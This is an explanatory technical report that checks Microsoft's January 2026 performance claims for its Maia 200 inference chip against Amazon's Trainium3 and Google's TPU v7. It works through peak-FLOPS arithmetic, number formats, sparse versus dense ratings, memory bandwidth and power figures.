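# Microsoft's performance claims for Maia 200 against Amazon Trainium and Google TPU

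## What did Microsoft claim, and what do the terms mean?

Maia 200 is a processor for running AI models. Microsoft designed it for its own data centres and announced it on 26 January 2026, a little over two years after its first in-house AI chip, Maia 100. At the launch, Microsoft claimed advantages over two rival chips, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's seventh-generation Tensor Processing Unit (TPU v7, also called Ironwood), and over the hardware Microsoft already owned.

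Maia 200, the subject of Microsoft's January claims, already has a successor. Borkar and Dighe (2026) presented Maia 300 on 12 October 2026 in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*. Microsoft plans to make the Maia family the main system for running AI in its own products from 2027, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

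### The three chips and their makers

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are "hyperscalers", the industry's word for companies that run data centres on an enormous scale and rent out the computing power. All three offer graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and also design their own chips.

Microsoft made Maia 200 for inference, which means using a finished model to produce output. Training, which means building the model, places different demands on the hardware. Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud and AI group, announced the chip in a post titled *Maia 200*. He said it would serve several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to users of Microsoft 365 Copilot and of Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's Superintelligence team would also use it to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning. Both feed into training,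 but much of the computing they require is inference, because it consists of a model writing text. According to Shrout (2026) in *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon*, Microsoft focused on inference because it reasoned that a chip that has to do both jobs costs more and runs inference less efficiently.

Amazon's chip, Trainium3, is meant for a wider range of work. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, released servers with the chip on 2 December 2025. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) mentions only training in its title, but the text promises the "best token economics" for agents, reasoning and video generation, which mostly involve running models. The German technology outlet heise, in *Microsoft Azure*, called Microsoft's comparison imprecise because Trainium3 "primarily targets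 training". That is a fair point about the chip's design, though AWS clearly wants customers to use it for inference too.

Google built TPU v7 for both large-scale training and inference, in groups of up to 9,216 chips, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Constellation Research's *Microsoft launches Maia 200 as custom AI silicon accelerates* notes that Google used its TPUs to train its Gemini models. Google also sells TPUs, and SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7 Ironwood* reports that TPU v7 is the first it has offered to other companies for their own inference, and that the AI developer Anthropic alone has committed to more than a million TPUs.

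Companies design their own chips mostly to save money. A company trains a model once, or every so often, but it pays for inference whenever anyone uses the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the three companies' efforts to this ongoing cost and to the price of Nvidia's GPUs. *Microsoft Maia 200 Beats Blackwell's Efficiency* (xpu.pub, 2026) likewise attributes Microsoft's effort to GPU prices, which demand has driven up, and to the lower operating cost of a chip that draws less power. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, adds that custom chips are not as fast as Nvidia's best but typically give much better performance for the price. Microsoft (2026) also gives an engineering reason, arguing that it can fit its chips, models and applications to one another because it develops all three.

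The term "in-house" slightly overstates how independently these companies develop their chips. Google works with Broadcom on its TPUs, and heise reports that industry insiders assume Microsoft pays the chip company Marvell as a development partner. Microsoft doesn't intend Maia to replace the Nvidia and AMD chips it buys, and will keep using them wherever they suit a job better, according to Shrout.

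### What Guthrie wrote

All three comparisons are in the first paragraph of the launch post. Guthrie claimed "three times the FP4 performance of the third generation Amazon Trainium". He gave no number for Google, claiming only "FP8 performance above Google's seventh generation TPU". He also claimed "30% better performance per dollar than the latest generation hardware in our fleet today", referring to Microsoft's own data centres. FP4 and FP8 are ways of storing numbers in four and eight bits.

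Guthrie concluded from the comparisons with Amazon and Google that Maia 200 is the "most performant, first-party silicon from any hyperscaler". First-party silicon means chips that a company designs for its own use, so the claim doesn't cover Nvidia.

All three claims use the word "performance", but in the comparisons with the two rival chips it means peak specifications, which is narrower than how fast a chip does its job. The claims themselves don't include the word "peak". Further down the post is an image of a table titled "Industry-leading capability", and Microsoft's attached description calls the contents "peak specifications" for the three chips. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026), Microsoft's technical post of the same day, also uses that label for Maia 200's figures. Guthrie acknowledged a few paragraphs later in his own post that "FLOPS aren't the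 only ingredient for faster AI".

### The vocabulary

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Chip" might be one token and "petaflops" three. The model processes all the tokens of a question together, then produces its answer one token at a time. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* calls the answering phase "decode". Cloud companies also count output and cost by the token.

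A model is made up of billions of numbers called weights, and the number format sets how many bits each weight takes up. BF16 uses 16 bits, and SemiAnalysis describes it as the format in which developers train most models. FP8 uses 8 bits and FP4 uses 4. A model with 200 billion weights therefore takes up 400 gigabytes in BF16, 200 in FP8 and about 100 in FP4. Numbers with fewer bits take less time to move, and many chips also do arithmetic on them faster.

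Using fewer bits reduces precision. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, and NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* likens the usual four-bit format to a ruler with 15 marks: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, together with the negatives. A weight of 2.3 rounds to 2, and a weight of 5.2 rounds to 6. To make this workable, engineers give each small group of weights a shared scale factor. With a factor of 0.01, for instance, the positive marks run from 0.005 to 0.06. The names MXFP4 and MXFP8, which AWS uses for Trainium3, refer to formats with such shared factors.

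A chip can store numbers in four bits without being able to calculate in four bits. It can keep weights in a small format to save space, then widen them just before the arithmetic. According to Dighe and Levin, Maia 200 has circuits for such conversions and can also multiply eight-bit numbers by four-bit ones directly.

FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, measure how fast a chip does arithmetic. An operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers just described. A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS. Peak throughput is the rate a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. Engineers calculate this upper limit from the chip's design, without running any model. If the arithmetic units spend half their time waiting for data, the chip delivers half its peak.

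Peak figures also come in dense and sparse versions. A dense figure counts only the multiplications a chip actually performs, while a sparse figure also counts the multiplications by zero that it skips. For example, if a chip has to multiply 3, 0, 5 and 0 by 2, 7, 1 and 4, pair by pair, and add the results, it can skip the two pairs that contain a zero. It then performs two multiplications, but its sparse rating counts all four. The gap can be large. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 671 TFLOPS dense and 2,517 TFLOPS sparse for Trainium3 in 16-bit formats. Comparing one maker's sparse figure with another's dense figure is therefore meaningless.

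Arithmetic units get most of their data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. HBM holds the model's weights and working data. Most leading AI chips use it, and only three companies make it on a globally competitive scale (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, *High Bandwidth Memory*, 2026). Its capacity, in gigabytes, determines how large a model fits. In BF16, the 200-billion-weight model above is too big for the HBM of any of the three chips, but its four-bit version would fit on each.

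Bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s). At 7 TB/s, Maia 200 needs about 14 milliseconds to read 100 gigabytes of weights. Bandwidth often limits decode, because each step reads many weights but does fairly little arithmetic with them. SemiAnalysis' *Memory bandwidth* states that a program waiting for memory gains little from additional FLOPS.

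SRAM is memory on the processor. It is much faster than HBM, but there is much less of it. Maia 200 has 272 megabytes, with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s by Shrout's figures. Almost none of a 100-gigabyte model fits in that, so the chip uses SRAM to hold the data it is currently working on. This saves time and energy because the chip accesses HBM less often.

The largest models, or models with very many users, need several chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Scale-up bandwidth is the speed of the direct links between these chips. Makers may count one direction or both. Each Maia 200 can send 1.4 TB/s while receiving another 1.4 TB/s, so its bandwidth can be correctly given as either 1.4 or 2.8 TB/s.

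Thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained power, in watts, that engineers design a chip's cooling to handle. Guthrie gave Maia 200's TDP as 750 watts. A chip that drew that much around the clock would use 18 kilowatt-hours a day, not counting the rest of the server.

Performance per dollar is useful output divided by the cost of producing it. If one system generates 10 million tokens for $10 and another generates 13 million for $10, the second has 30% better performance per dollar. The result depends on which costs are counted. The $10 could be the purchase price alone or the total cost of ownership (TCO), which adds power, hosting and upkeep over the life of the hardware.

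### The specification table

Microsoft published its table as an image. The version below uses figures from transcriptions by heise and by Shrout, who writes for the research firm Signal65. Signal65 discloses that it consults for companies the report mentions. Only Shrout's transcription labels the throughput rows "dense".

| Peak specification, per chip | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|
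| FP4 throughput (TFLOPS) | 10,145 | 2,517 | blank in heise, 4,614 in Shrout |
| FP8 throughput (TFLOPS) | 5,072 | 2,517 | 4,614 |
| BF16 throughput (TFLOPS) | 1,268 | 671 | 2,307 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 144 | 192 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions (TB/s) | 2.8 | 2.2–2.56 | 1.2 |

The table's figures for the rival chips closely match those in the rivals' own documents. AWS lists 2,517 TFLOPS for both MXFP8 and MXFP4, and its BF16 figure of 671 is the dense one, so Microsoft did not mix dense and sparse ratings there. Google Cloud gives the same 4,614 and 2,307 TFLOPS for TPU v7, with a memory bandwidth of 7,380 gigabytes per second, which rounds to the 7.4 in the table. AWS states Trainium3's memory in gibibytes, which are about 7% larger than gigabytes, but the industry uses the two units loosely, and Google Cloud uses both on a single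 page.

The exception is the FP4 cell for TPU v7. Google Cloud publishes peak figures only for BF16 and FP8, and SemiAnalysis states that the chip has no native FP4. Press reports from the launch are also consistent with a blank cell. The Computerworld article excerpted in Briefly's *Microsoft launches its second generation AI inference chip, Maia 200* compares Maia 200's FP4 figure only with Trainium3's and mentions the TPU only for FP8. CRN's *Microsoft Takes On AWS, Google And Nvidia With Maia 200 AI Chip* does the same. Shrout's copy gives 4,614, which is identical to the FP8 figure, without explanation. The reasoning may have been that a TPU could store weights in four bits, widen them and then calculate at its FP8 speed. That would be a defensible estimate of what a customer gets, but Google has not published it as a specification, and the blank is the better reading.

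The copies also give different link speeds, but only because they count differently. heise gives one-way figures of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.6 TB/s, while CRN, which took its numbers from Microsoft's launch material, gives two-way figures. The odd range for Trainium3 probably comes from AWS, which quotes 2.56 TB/s for the chip but 2,048 gibibytes per second (2.2 TB/s) per chip in its specifications for complete servers.

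heise's copy also has a row of estimated TDPs: 880 watts for Maia 200, 700 for Trainium3 and 1,000 for TPU v7. The 880 does not match Guthrie's 750. heise itself was unsure whether its figure covered the processor alone or also the memory and the network ports. Google does not publish the TPU's power draw; xpu.pub inferred about a kilowatt per chip from Google's statement that 9,216 of them need nearly 10 megawatts. None of these numbers is firm enough to support a comparison of efficiency.

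TPU v7 has higher BF16 throughput and slightly more memory bandwidth than Maia 200. Guthrie's claims concern the two narrow formats, which Microsoft expects inference to run in and where it concentrated Maia 200's arithmetic capacity.

### Ratios of specifications and a ratio of costs

In its comparisons with Trainium3 and TPU v7, Microsoft compares a peak figure for its own chip with a peak figure for the other company's chip. Anyone with the makers' documents can check these comparisons without running a model or knowing a price. They don't show how many tokens per second any of the chips produces.

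The 30% figure is a ratio of Microsoft's own costs. To check it, a reader would need to know which machines count as the latest generation in the fleet, which models they ran, and what Microsoft pays for everything. The launch posts provide none of this, and a Microsoft web page on the chip describes the baseline only as "existing systems".

Guthrie did not claim that Maia 200 is 30% cheaper to use than Amazon's or Google's chips, though Microsoft's claims are easy to misread that way when combined. CRN pointed out at the time that Microsoft had offered no comparison of cost or energy use with its competitors. Dighe and Levin came closest when they said Maia 200 is among the accelerators with the highest FP4 throughput per dollar in any cloud, but they gave no price and named no rival.

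## How is a peak petaFLOPS figure obtained?

A peak figure is the product of three numbers:

peak operations per second = multiply-add units × 2 × clock rate

Language models do most of their arithmetic in matrix multiplication, which means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total. A multiply-add unit completes one such step per clock cycle, and engineers count the step as two operations. A small chip with 1,000 units and a clock of 1 GHz (a billion cycles per second) therefore has a peak of 1,000 × 2 × 1 billion = 2 trillion operations per second, or 2 TFLOPS.

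### The arithmetic behind 10,145

Microsoft published enough detail in an August 2026 technical paper to do the same calculation for Maia 200. The chip has four clusters of nine or ten "tiles", each with a matrix-multiplication unit. In FP4, that unit multiplies two blocks of 32 by 64 numbers in a single cycle. The result has 32 × 32 entries, each the sum of 64 products, so the unit does 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, that makes 262 TFLOPS per tile at 2 GHz, and 9,437 TFLOPS for 36 tiles (nine per cluster).

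The January figure was 10,145. Microsoft doesn't state the clock rate it used, but 36 tiles at 2.15 GHz give exactly that number, as well as the FP8 and BF16 figures. Forty tiles at 1.935 GHz would also fit. Thirty-six is more likely, because Microsoft's tests used nine tiles per cluster and Dighe and Levin mention spare tiles, which let Microsoft use chips with a manufacturing defect.

| Format | Multiply-adds per tile per cycle | Peak of 36 tiles at 2 GHz (TFLOPS) | Peak of 36 tiles at 2.15 GHz (TFLOPS) |
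|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 65,536 | 9,437 | 10,145 |
| FP8 | 32,768 | 4,719 | 5,072 |
| BF16 | 8,192 | 1,180 | 1,268 |

The clock is the same in every row, so the ratio of 8 to 4 to 1 comes entirely from the circuitry in the middle of the tile. Multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry, so a designer can fit more multipliers into the same area and choose how many to add for each format. Microsoft gave Maia 200 four times as much FP8 throughput as BF16, while Google only doubled it on TPU v7, and Amazon's Trainium3 is no faster in FP4 than in FP8. Maia 200 also accepts a six-bit format, which runs at the FP8 rate but uses less energy. A peak petaFLOPS figure therefore needs a named format, since Maia 200's is ten in FP4 but one and a quarter in BF16.

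A maker can calculate these numbers before it has a finished chip, because no model has to run. The unit count comes from the design, and the maker chooses which clock rate to quote. The formula doesn't include memory, so Maia 200's peak would still be 10,145 teraFLOPS with half the memory bandwidth.

### What lowers it in use

Clock speed is the easiest input to get wrong because it varies. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises faster than speed, and a chip that reaches its power or temperature limit slows down. Operators may also slow it deliberately. Maia 200's four clusters have separately adjustable clocks. Microsoft describes one configuration for prefill, with fast compute and fast memory, and another for generating tokens, with slower compute and fast memory. Peak throughput is proportional to the compute clock, so a Maia 200 in the second configuration has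 a lower peak than the figure in the table.

Waiting for memory also keeps the chip below its peak. At 2 GHz, Maia 200 can do 4,719 trillion FP8 operations per second and fetch 7 trillion bytes per second from HBM, a ratio of about 674 operations per byte that engineers call the ridge point. A multiplication that does fewer operations per byte leaves arithmetic units idle, however good the software is, and token generation for a single user does only about two. In Microsoft's tests below the ridge point, the chip reached at most 51% of its peak memory bandwidth in BF16 and 56% in FP8.

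Awkward matrix shapes also waste capacity. A unit built for blocks of 32 rows handles 32 rows in one pass, but 33 rows need two, and the second pass has one row of real work and 31 of padding, so utilization drops to 52%. Real models produce such leftovers constantly. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks, the number of tokens arriving at each sub-network changes at every step. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes Google engineers' work to regroup these uneven batches into shapes that a TPU's matrix units can use efficiently.

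The same engineers found that communication took a good deal of time, because chips that share a model have to wait for one another's results. The TPU software had been sending the choice of sub-networks and their weighting in two separate exchanges. Combining them saved about 80 microseconds per layer on DeepSeek-V3, or 4.6 milliseconds per pass through the 58 affected layers. Another change moved the summing of partial results to a different part of the chip, where it could overlap with other work. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, throughput rose by 4.1% to 14.2%, depending on how many requests the system was serving at once. TPU v7's peak of 4,614 TFLOPS did not change.

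Systems software often determines the gap between theoretical peak and real throughput, according to Tri Dao, chief scientist of the AI company Together AI, quoted in *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025). In an extreme case, the software achieves none of the listed throughput. Nvidia's specifications for its B300 GPU list a throughput for INT8, a format for eight-bit whole numbers. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (Chen, 2026) reports that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, by default cannot run INT8 calculations on the B300. The model loads completely, but vLLM stops with an error at the first calculation because it ships no INT8 matrix routine for that generation of GPU. A setting reroutes the work to another routine, whose speed on the B300 Chen did not measure.

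### Achieved against peak

Microsoft tested Maia 200 on 6,143 matrix multiplications in sizes relevant to inference. The chip ran "unthrottled" at 2 GHz, fetching its inputs from HBM and writing the results back each time. The best BF16 result was 99.69% of peak, and the best FP8 result was 96%.

These are very high percentages, but they refer to the peak at 2 GHz. Against the figures Microsoft published in January, the best BF16 result of about 1,176 TFLOPS is 93%. The FP8 result is about 90%. (It can't be pinned down further, because the paper prints an FP8 peak of 4,785 TFLOPS where its own formula gives 4,719. The ridge point of 674 matches the lower number, so 4,785 is probably a slip.)

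They are also best cases. The paper reports more than 90% of BF16 peak for matrix multiplications that each require over 58 trillion operations. One of these would occupy the chip for about 50 milliseconds, longer than Microsoft's target of 20 to 30 milliseconds for producing a token. Multiplications that large can occur while the chip processes a long prompt, but not while it generates the answer.

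The paper tests BF16 and FP8, which it describes as "the most relevant formats today", but not FP4. The January comparison with Trainium3 was entirely about FP4, so the paper doesn't test it directly. FP8 and FP4 use the same tiles and data paths, so there is no particular reason to expect FP4 to fall far short of its peak. But FP4 arithmetic runs twice as fast, which makes it harder to keep the units supplied with data, and FP8 already reached a share of its peak a few points below BF16's.

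Plain matrix multiplication is also the most favorable test for a chip like this. Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, mixes matrix multiplication with other operations that the matrix units can't do. Maia 200 runs those on its vector processors, whose combined peak at 2 GHz is about 110 TFLOPS in 16-bit formats, roughly 1% of the headline FP4 figure. Microsoft presented attention results in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the best result as 1.65 petaFLOPS but doesn't name the number format. That result is above the chip's BF16 peak, so at least part of the calculation must have used a format with fewer bits. It is about a third of the FP8 peak.

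Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, measured Nvidia's B200 GPU with small programs that issue a stream of independent multiplications to keep the matrix units busy. They measured 3,851 TFLOPS in FP8 and 7,700 in FP4. They report the FP8 result as 96% of a peak they calculated themselves, about 4,000 TFLOPS. It is 86% of Nvidia's published peak of 4,500.

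In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, give lower figures for GPUs. Their figures come from matrix multiplications chosen to maximise throughput, with shapes unlike those in real workloads.

| Chip | Test | Share of the maker's published peak |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 200, BF16 | best of 6,143 matrix multiplications | 93% |
| Maia 200, FP8 | best of 6,143 matrix multiplications | about 90% |
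| Maia 200, attention | best result shown at Hot Chips | about 33%, if FP8 |
| Nvidia B200, FP8 | stream of independent multiplications | 86% |
| Nvidia Hopper generation | favourable matrix multiplications | about 80% |
| Nvidia Blackwell generation | favourable matrix multiplications | 70s |
| AMD MI300 series | favourable matrix multiplications | 50s to 60s |

The rows come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the chips, but it does show how much a favourable test can raise the result. Patel and his co-authors use 30% of peak as a rule of thumb for what Nvidia's GPUs reach in actual training.

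### Are some makers' peaks easier to reach?

Patel and colleagues argue that some peak figures are harder to reach than others, and that Google's are among the easier ones. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to buyers who compare specification sheets, so both have a reason to publish the largest number they can defend. Their chips continually adjust their clock speed according to power and heat. The companies calculate the peak from the highest clock speed the chip could ever reach, even if power delivery keeps the chip from holding that speed for long. Google built TPUs mainly for itself and had less to gain from a flattering figure.

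They also warn about tests that fill the matrices with zeros. Multiplying zeros switches very few transistors, so the chip draws less power and can maintain its clock speed, which makes the peak figure look more attainable than it is.

Patel and his co-authors mention a kinder interpretation of Nvidia's practice, which is that Nvidia may be better at managing variable clocks and so may be comfortable quoting the top speed. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran also measured 86%, higher than the percentages in the 70s that SemiAnalysis reports for the same generation, though Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's test puts less strain on the rest of the chip.

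The argument is weaker for Google. The article suggests that a skilled customer such as Anthropic could reach 40% of a TPU's peak in training, but this is an estimate. The later test by Ibarra and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, checks the claim indirectly. They ran the same FP8 model on TPU v7, B200 and B300, which have almost the same published FP8 peak (4,614 TFLOPS for the TPU and 4,500 for each GPU). If the TPU could reach much more of its peak than the GPUs could, it should have produced clearly more tokens. At 20 tokens per second for each user, it produced about 5% more per chip than either GPU, but at most other speeds it didn't beat them. This gives the claim little support, but doesn't refute it, because Google's software for outside customers was still in private beta and memory also affects token output.

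Microsoft appears to do what Nvidia does, but to a lesser degree. Maia 200's clock speed is variable, and if the 36-tile calculation is right, the headline figures are based on a clock 7.5% faster than the one Microsoft used in its tests. That difference hardly affects a claim of threefold performance, but it matters more when two chips' stated peaks are close, as those of Maia 200 and TPU v7 are in FP8.

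### The GB200 and the sparse figure

heise mentioned, alongside Maia 200's 10,145 TFLOPS in FP4, that Nvidia's GB200 achieves up to 20,000. Anyone who takes those two numbers at face value will conclude that Nvidia's product is twice as fast. But the 20,000 is a sparse figure, as heise noted, and Chen quotes the footnote with which Nvidia explains the relationship on a datasheet for a related GPU: "Dense is ½ sparse spec shown." The dense figure is therefore about 10,000, practically the same as Maia 200's.

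To get the sparse rate, a developer has to prepare a model so that half of its weights are zero, in a regular pattern that the hardware can skip. A model without that pattern runs at the dense rate at best.

The formula confirms Shrout's "dense" label for Maia 200, since units times two times clock gives 10,145 without an extra factor for skipped zeros. The chip can store matrices in a compressed form that leaves out zeros and can expand them to full size as it loads them, which reduces memory traffic without raising the FLOPS.

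The GB200 comparison also depends on what counts as one chip. Nvidia uses the name for a module with two GPUs and a conventional processor, and each GPU consists of two pieces of silicon. heise wrote that the GB200 "consists of two AI chips" and draws around 1.2 kilowatts. The 20,000 figure is almost certainly for one GPU. Chen lists 9,000 sparse TFLOPS in FP8 for a single B200, and doubling that for FP4 gives 18,000, close to the 20,000. Maia 200 is a single piece of silicon. Nvidia's chip can therefore look twice as fast as Maia 200, equally fast or half as fast, depending on whether one compares its sparse rating, its dense rating or its dense rating per piece of silicon.

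### 750 watts or 880?

The two power figures for Maia 200, 750 and 880 watts, may also cover different components. Microsoft's launch post gives 750 watts for the "SoC" (system on a chip), which here means the processor with its tiles, SRAM and network controllers. The August paper uses the same term, and ServeTheHome reported 750 watts from Hot Chips as the "total chip TDP". The 880 watts in heise's table is an estimate that may also include the memory and the network ports.

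The paper says the 28 network controllers are built into the processor, so any power figure for the processor includes them. It is less clear whether the 750-watt figure includes the memory. The paper gives that figure in a sentence about the whole package, which includes the HBM, but labels it "SoC TDP". If the 750-watt figure excludes the HBM and the 880-watt figure includes it, the 130-watt difference would be about 22 watts for each of the six memory stacks. That is plausible and would reconcile the two figures, but it's a guess.

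For the chip itself, 750 watts is the better figure, since Microsoft has given it repeatedly and without calling it an estimate. It gives a peak FP4 efficiency of 13.5 TFLOPS per watt, compared with 11.5 using the other figure. Both efficiencies are a calculated peak divided by a cooling specification. Microsoft's paper doesn't report how much power the chip drew during the matrix tests, so it doesn't show whether Maia 200 can hold 2.15 GHz within 750 watts.

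## Is Maia 200 three times as fast as Trainium3 at four-bit arithmetic?

On paper, Maia 200 is about four times as fast. Microsoft's table lists peak FP4 performance of 10,145 TFLOPS for Maia 200 and 2,517 TFLOPS for Trainium3, a ratio of 4.03. Guthrie's post contains both that table and the claim of "three times the FP4 performance". CRN and Shrout reported a factor of four.

The ratio would be exactly three if Trainium3 had a peak of about 3,380 TFLOPS, or Maia 200 one of only about 7,550, but neither number appears in the makers' documents. Out-of-date information about Trainium3 doesn't explain the discrepancy either, because Microsoft correctly copied the 2,517 TFLOPS figure from an AWS specification page dated 2 December 2025, almost eight weeks before Microsoft's launch.

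### Where the three might come from

Microsoft does not appear to have explained the difference, so any account of it is conjecture.

A wording error is the explanation that best fits the numbers. Maia 200's peak exceeds Trainium3's by 7,628 TFLOPS, which is 3.03 times Trainium3's peak. Someone at Microsoft may have calculated that Maia 200 has "three times more" throughput, meaning four times as much, and someone else may have changed the phrase to "three times the". This is only a guess about the drafting, and the published wording has just one natural meaning, which is three times as much.

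Microsoft may instead have rounded down on purpose. The 10,145 figure appears to assume a clock of 2.15 GHz. At the 2 GHz Microsoft used in its tests, the ratio falls to 3.75, and it stays above three until Maia 200 slows to about 1.6 GHz. Microsoft runs the chip's arithmetic units more slowly when the chip is generating tokens, so it had some reason to prefer a claim that would still hold at a lower clock.

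Throughput per watt is the weakest of the explanations. Maia 200 has 3.2 times the FP4 throughput per watt of Trainium3, using the estimated TDPs in heise's table (880 watts for Maia 200 and 700 for Trainium3). But Guthrie doesn't mention power in that sentence, and the ratio would be 3.8 with the 750 watts given for Maia 200 in the same post.

Whatever the reason, the claim errs on the modest side. As a statement about peak FP4 throughput, "three times" is true as a minimum.

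### Why the gap is so wide in FP4

Maia 200's lead over Trainium3 is twice as large in FP4 as in FP8 because Maia 200 runs twice as fast with four-bit numbers as with eight-bit ones, while Trainium3 runs at the same speed with both. Microsoft's table lists identical FP4 and FP8 speeds for Trainium3. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a manual for programmers who write low-level code for the chip, confirms that matrix multiplication in either MXFP8 or MXFP4 runs at four times the BF16 rate.

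The manual also gives enough detail to rebuild the peak figure. Trainium3 has eight cores, and each core has a grid of 128 by 128 processing elements that multiply and add. In BF16, an element handles one pair of numbers per clock cycle. In the two narrow formats it handles four pairs, whether the numbers have eight bits or four. The clock runs at 2.4 GHz, so:

8 cores × 128 × 128 elements × 4 pairs × 2 operations × 2.4 GHz = 2,517 TFLOPS

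The calculation reaches 2,517 without skipping any zeros, so the FP4 figure is dense, like Maia 200's, even though AWS's sparse rating for 16-bit formats happens to be the same number.

Each Trainium3 core therefore performs 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle in FP4, the same as one Maia 200 tile. Maia 200 has 36 tiles in use, if the calculation from its published peak is right, and Trainium3 has eight cores. Maia 200 would then perform 4.5 times as many multiply-adds per cycle, or 4.03 times as many per second because Trainium3 has a faster clock (2.4 GHz against 2.15 GHz). In FP8, a Maia 200 tile does half as many per cycle while a Trainium3 core does the same number, so the ratio halves.

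According to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), Amazon doubled FP8 throughput over the previous generation within the same silicon area and power budget, partly by leaving BF16 throughput almost unchanged. AWS's own figures fit that account, with FP8 rising from 1,299 TFLOPS on Trainium2 to 2,517 on Trainium3 and BF16 from 667 to 671. Trainium2 didn't support MXFP4.

Nvidia's chips have a similar lead over Trainium3 in FP4. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* compares a 144-chip Trainium3 system with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPU packages. The two are nearly equal in FP8, with 362.5 petaFLOPS for the Amazon system and 360 for the Nvidia rack. The Nvidia rack reaches 1,080 petaFLOPS in FP4, while the Amazon system remains at 362.5. Microsoft chose to compare the chips in FP4, the format in which Trainium3 does worst against almost any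 recent rival.

### What Trainium3 does with four-bit numbers

Amazon's chip supports FP4, which reduces storage and data movement but is no faster than FP8 at arithmetic. In MXFP4, each group of 32 numbers shares one eight-bit scale factor, so a weight takes up 4.25 bits on average, against 8.25 in MXFP8. The chip's matrix unit accepts four-bit numbers directly, multiplies them, applies the scale factors and outputs a 16-bit or 32-bit result in a single instruction. Programmers pack the inputs in fours in both formats. A pack of four-bit numbers takes up half as much memory as a pack of eight-bit numbers but occupies the matrix unit for just as long.

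That saving helps a lot during decode, when the chip spends much of its time fetching weights. Reading a 200-billion-weight model from Trainium3's memory takes about 20 milliseconds in four bits. The eight-bit version would take twice as long at the same bandwidth, and it is too big for one chip's memory.

For this reason, Patel and colleagues argue that the missing FP4 speed-up matters less in decode than it appears from the specifications. Amazon, or a customer such as Anthropic, can store the weights in its own four-bit format, widen them on the chip and do the arithmetic in MXFP8. Engineers call this W4A8, for four-bit weights and eight-bit activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes). The chip then fetches weights as quickly as it would in a pure four-bit calculation.

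Trainium3 seems better suited to this mixed arrangement. AWS's programming manual describes a hardware instruction that converts 16-bit activations to MXFP8 while a model runs, but no equivalent for MXFP4. Patel and colleagues describe the conversion hardware as covering both formats, but the manual is the better authority on a point this specific.

The argument holds only when memory limits speed. During prefill, when the chip processes a whole prompt at once, the arithmetic units limit speed instead, so Maia 200 could in principle use its full FP4 advantage if the model tolerates four-bit activations as well as four-bit weights. Trainium3 also has no hardware support for calculating in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format with smaller groups and finer scale factors. It can store weights in NVFP4, but software has to convert them, and Patel and colleagues expect users to need more elaborate methods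 to preserve accuracy.

### The other ratios

Maia 200's lead is smaller on every other line of the table.

| Specification | Maia 200 relative to Trainium3 | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 throughput | 4.03 | prefill with four-bit weights and activations |
| FP8 throughput | 2.02 | prefill in eight bits |
| BF16 throughput | 1.89 | models kept in 16 bits |
| HBM capacity | 1.50 | how large a model fits |
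| HBM bandwidth | 1.43 | decode |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 1.09 to 1.27 | models spread over several chips |
| SRAM capacity | about 1 | keeping current data on the chip |

The FP4 row isn't relevant to a buyer who runs FP8 models. The FP8 arithmetic ratio is 2.02, which is more useful for estimating speed on long prompts and large batches than for estimating how fast the chips generate answers. When memory bandwidth limits speed, the bandwidth ratio of 1.43 is the better guide. Storing the weights in four bits and calculating in eight doesn't change either ratio, because both chips can do it.

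The capacity ratio can determine how many chips a customer needs. The 200-billion-weight model takes up a little over 200 gigabytes in FP8. One Maia 200 can hold it in 216 gigabytes, with almost no room left for the data of the conversations it is serving. A Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes, so the model needs two. Together, those two chips would have more memory bandwidth than one Maia 200, so Amazon would lead on speed even though Microsoft looks better on capacity. The better deal would depend on price.

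AWS's use of gibibytes for Trainium3's memory does not change the 1.50 capacity ratio. Maia 200 has six stacks of HBM and Trainium3 has four, and the stated capacity works out at 36 per stack on both chips. The bandwidth ratio is slightly less than 1.50 because Amazon runs its memory faster. Patel and colleagues put Trainium3's data rate at 9.6 gigabits per second per pin, the highest they had seen for this type of memory.

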